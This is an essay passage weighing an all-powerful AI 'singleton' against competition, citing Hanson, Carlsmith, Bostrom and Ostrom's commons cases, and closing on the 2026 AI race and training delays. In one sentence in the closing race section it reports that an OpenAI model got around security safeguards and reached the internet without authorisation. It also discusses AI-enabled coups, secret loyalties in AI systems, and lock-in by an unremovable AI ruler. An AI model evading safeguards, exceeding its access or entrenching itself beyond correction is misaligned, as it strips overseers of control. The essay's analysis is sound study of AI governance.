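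Hanson and Alexander disagree most about how much values should be allowed to change. Hanson imagines descendants who communicate so much by text that they stop talking aloud and mostly lose interest in music, though they still enjoy other arts. He doesn't find this terrible, and certainly not terrible enough to risk everything on an AI god. He points out that nobody wants to fix people's taste in clothes forever. Alexander never says how general a value must be before it deserves permanent protection, a question the builders of a Gardener would have to settle for everyone.

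Many readers told Hanson that Alexander had only meant that bad equilibria are bad. Hanson replied that Alexander had expressed a mood well, but that this didn't support the plan for an AI ruler. He recommends testing solutions to ordinary bad equilibria on a small scale, since a few successes make it easier to persuade others to join.

In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that even governments that work well could make stagnation worse. Ancient governments ran only a small part of life, probably because they weren't good at running more. They left much to competition, which weeded out customs that didn't work. A more competent government could manage with much less competition, so its culture could drift further into dysfunction before anything corrected it.

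Hanson admits that this applies to his own invention, futarchy, in which voters choose goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. If it works as well as he hopes, organisations will grow, and a world government might even form. He expects some places to use their new competence well and others to ruin themselves faster, and thinks these differences would help in the long run, after a painful transition. That depends on there being many places, because a world government that chose badly would have no successful neighbour to replace it.

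### The wish for control

The odds of getting a good singleton also depend on who builds it. In his essay on Alexander and Yudkowsky, Carlsmith examines how a person comes to want total control. He starts from "deep atheism", a basic distrust of nature and of intelligence by itself. Someone who cannot rely on evolution, markets or tradition to produce anything good may conclude that the only safe course is to control everything.

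Yudkowsky thinks humanity's only hope is for someone to use AI to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI. He doesn't advocate this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. Carlsmith asks what else a person with that much power could do.

People usually learn from experience to be wary of such projects. They try to fix a partner, plan an economy or redesign an ecosystem, and discover that they understood less than they thought. But a person who expects to become superintelligent, or to command something that is, can dismiss these failures as the mistakes of ignorant and weak people.

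Belief in superintelligence weakens another ordinary reason for sharing power, the thought that somebody wiser should have it. Carlsmith gives the example of Abraham Lincoln. If you and Lincoln could both raise your intelligence and knowledge to the maximum, you would then differ mainly in what you cared about, and people tend to trust their own values.

This suggests that those keenest to build a singleton may overestimate their chances and see little need for checks on themselves, though it doesn't show that a singleton would be bad. Carlsmith does accept some control. He thinks it should be illegal to build biological weapons in a basement, and that if the reasons for such laws extend to AI, people should accept what follows.

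In a related dispute in November 2026, AI companies debated whether humans should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box" (Mills, 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Some Anthropic employees had come to expect that humanity would safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea. He wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

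Unlike the three dangers, Amodei's objection would apply even to a Gardener that made no mistakes. People who value self-government for its own sake lose something under any ruler they cannot remove, however well it looks after them.

### How long a bad regime could last

Tyrannies have ended because the ruler died, officials changed sides, subjects rebelled or neighbours invaded. A singleton has no neighbours, and Bostrom thinks it might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it prevent every challenge from within.

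Later work describes how AI could remove the remaining causes. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group could use AI to replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation every coup has needed until now, and could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people rely on. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a detailed set of values and pursue it for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. Human constitutions change partly because their authors die and later generations disagree about what they meant. A digital regime could keep copies of its founders' minds, protect them against errors and consult them about what they meant. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that rulers might not age, and might design their successors to agree with them.

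These arguments are about what technology would allow, and such a regime would have to be extremely stable. If it has a 1 per cent chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of lasting 69 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it must keep the annual risk below about one in 1.4 million. Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows this is possible. The regime would have to foresee internal conflicts and changes in its surroundings, and control which of its own institutions, officials and ideas survive and spread. He also isn't sure that technology will eventually reach a maximum and let people shape the world as they wish, as many futurists assume.

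Values might also become fixed without a ruler. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Qiu, He and colleagues studied a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users, and learn again from what those users write. In records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, they found sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions came out. Less varied conversations fall far short of a permanent moral error, but if the loop is strong enough, even a world of many independent countries could lose the disagreement it needs to discover its mistakes.

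Alexander's Gardener would have to be impossible to overthrow, because otherwise competition would return. The same features that kept it in power would make a tyranny last, and nobody could correct a mistake in the Gardener's values unless it allowed them to.

### A ruler that mostly leaves people alone

Bostrom argues that a singleton could enforce a few basic laws and otherwise leave people alone. It need not be rigid, unimaginative and power-seeking like a large human bureaucracy. It could keep many different societies within its territory, so that they could learn from each other's successes and people could leave failing ones. It might even use evolutionary methods to increase diversity.

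This answers the charge of stagnation well, since most of the competition that Hanson wants to keep could continue inside the singleton. The singleton would only have to stop competitors from destroying one another or driving out those who devoted some of their resources to living well. But its own institutions could still decay, and there would be no competitor to replace them.

The answer to the danger of tyranny is weaker. A singleton that permits experiments because it can stop any that go wrong must be strong enough to stop everyone, and only its own restraint protects the people living under it. A minimal constitution fixes fewer values, which leaves less room for mistakes, but its founders still have to decide which developments are dangerous enough to forbid. They could allow later amendments, but a procedure that makes errors easy to correct also makes it easier for an ambitious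 group to rewrite the rules.

Bostrom also replies that a state or small group that gained a decisive lead in AI could harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources, and might become a singleton itself. A singleton that people had agreed on beforehand could share the benefits more fairly. If a singleton is coming anyway, refusing to plan for one doesn't keep power divided. But someone who thinks power will probably stay divided has much less reason to accept the risk of creating one.

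### Rules that users make for themselves

People have kept shared resources in good condition for centuries without either a ruler or unrestricted competition. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected such cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade any citizen to send more cows to the summer pastures than he could feed through the winter. An official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

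At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishermen divided their waters into named places and drew lots for them each September. Every day each boat moved one place along, so everyone got a turn at the best spots. Cheating was easy to notice because a man who found another boat in his place would complain at once.

In the arrangements that lasted, everybody knew who was entitled to use the resource. The users helped to make the rules, and they or people answerable to them watched for violations. A first offence usually brought only a small penalty, often much less than would deter a purely selfish person. On Alexander's lake, for example, a purely selfish farmer gains $299 for each month without a filter, so if his neighbours notice one such month in four, the fine must exceed $1,196 to deter him. Most people in Ostrom's communities were willing to follow the rules as long as they could see that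 others did, and the inspections reassured them of this.

This is strong evidence that people can escape a trap of choice, in which each competitor gives up something they all want. Alexander's farmers may not have needed a King of the Lake. The evidence is less encouraging for traps of replacement, in which competitors who never held a value drive out those who do. Local rules can help there only if members can keep those competitors out.

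Ostrom also recorded failures, and she judged both Alanya and Port Lameron Harbour, the Canadian fishery that one of Ricón's readers had mentioned, to be fragile. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), she and four colleagues warned that worldwide problems would be harder because they involve more participants with less in common, conditions change faster, and countries generally have to consent to the rules that bind them. There is also only one Earth, so people can't learn from mistakes made elsewhere, as one village can learn from another's.

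### Alliances that nobody can leave

Bostrom imagined permanent alliances on a larger scale. Their members would use mind-scanning and control over their own motivation so that none could later betray the others.

Such an alliance could end traps of choice among its members, because none of them could secretly break the agreement. It could also stop replacement within its borders, and beyond them if it defeated or contained everyone else. But agents that nobody needed as allies might get no protection.

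A commitment that nobody can withdraw could also make mistakes permanent. If the members misjudge the terms, they cannot leave, and they may no longer want to. Much the same technology would make a tyranny stable. A coalition that can inspect minds and fix their loyalties could use this ability to keep its promise to the weak, or to make sure that no subject ever thinks of rebelling. Which happens depends on whether the members adopt the commitments freely and while they still have roughly equal power.

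### Barring only the hunger for power

After Carlsmith's talk on whether goodness can compete, an audience member proposed a more modest rule that would allow every set of values except the locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that this might be enough if the other handicaps of good values turned out to be small. He would also exclude sadists, who aren't necessarily good at competing but want terrible things.

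The rule targets the trap that ordinary agreements cannot prevent. Locust-like agents gain nothing from a truce, so others have to prevent them from arising or becoming powerful. Barring such agents would not end traps of choice. Two countries that both want peace can still ruin themselves in an arms race, and they would need a treaty to prevent it.

A single prohibition would interfere with much less of life than a Gardener would, but it would still need powerful enforcement. Enforcers would have to recognise the forbidden values in minds with strong reasons to hide them, wherever such minds could grow. Carlsmith compares this to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

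It is also unclear how much power-seeking a rule should allow. Most people and organisations want some power, and many come to enjoy it for its own sake. A strict rule could criminalise ambitious politicians and growing companies, while a loose one would let selection make agents gradually more power-hungry. Carlsmith came to regret the word "locusts" because it makes these agents sound like pests, and he ended the talk with a poem written from a weed's viewpoint.

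He also warns against comparing the competitive world with our favourite version of a controlled one. A campaign for careful limits may end in something worse, such as a regime that keeps newcomers out as the old guilds did. When another member of the audience said that targeted limits on competition sounded a lot like what liberal democracies already do, such as banning dangerous weapons, Carlsmith agreed that his view was not far from this. Some technologies might require stricter control whatever anyone thinks of competition, because a single reckless user could destroy everyone.

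### The AI race in 2026

The companies building the most advanced AI describe their situation much as Alexander described the lake. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote in September that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse. He had hoped that Anthropic could start a "race to the top" by making safety something companies compete on, but he now thought they also had to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

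If they meant it, the race is at least partly a trap of choice, the kind an agreement can fix. Karpf is cautious because Anthropic was winning at the time. A rule that slows everyone down may also help the leader stay in front. Karpf also questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

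These delays show that the competition is not yet so fierce that any pause is fatal. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion on the stock market, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so it had some room to delay. But one company's delay gains the world very little time. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that this one would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, a figure that Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says is probably slightly too low.

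The delay holds up one training run while the company's other research continues. Anthropic will also try a measure that would slow progress more, waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on improving later models. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

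If one company stopped all its research, the world could gain little more time than that company's lead. If it were three months ahead and stopped for a year, a rival would reach the same point after three months. The world would gain the whole year if every company stopped. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

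Amodei's proposed laws would bind his competitors as well as his own company. They would require testing, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators, whom Lifland also supports, would monitor the companies as the official at Törbel monitored the farmers. Only a few companies are near the front of AI development, which Ostrom's work suggests would make coordination easier. But AI research is easier to hide than cattle, and the technology changes much faster than an Alpine pasture.

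*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* argues that companies, and eventually governments, must lay the groundwork for this kind of cooperation before they need it, or risk being unable to coordinate at all.

An American law would not bind Chinese companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an international agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

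The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to another Axios report. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

Unlike two prisoners in separate cells, the governments can talk, and their talks suggest that both see a shared danger. But the talks have not yet produced a public limit on training or a way for either side to check what the other is doing. Without such checks, the governments have the same reason to doubt each other as the farmers who signed the Filter Pact. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development, but as slowly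 as it could without losing.
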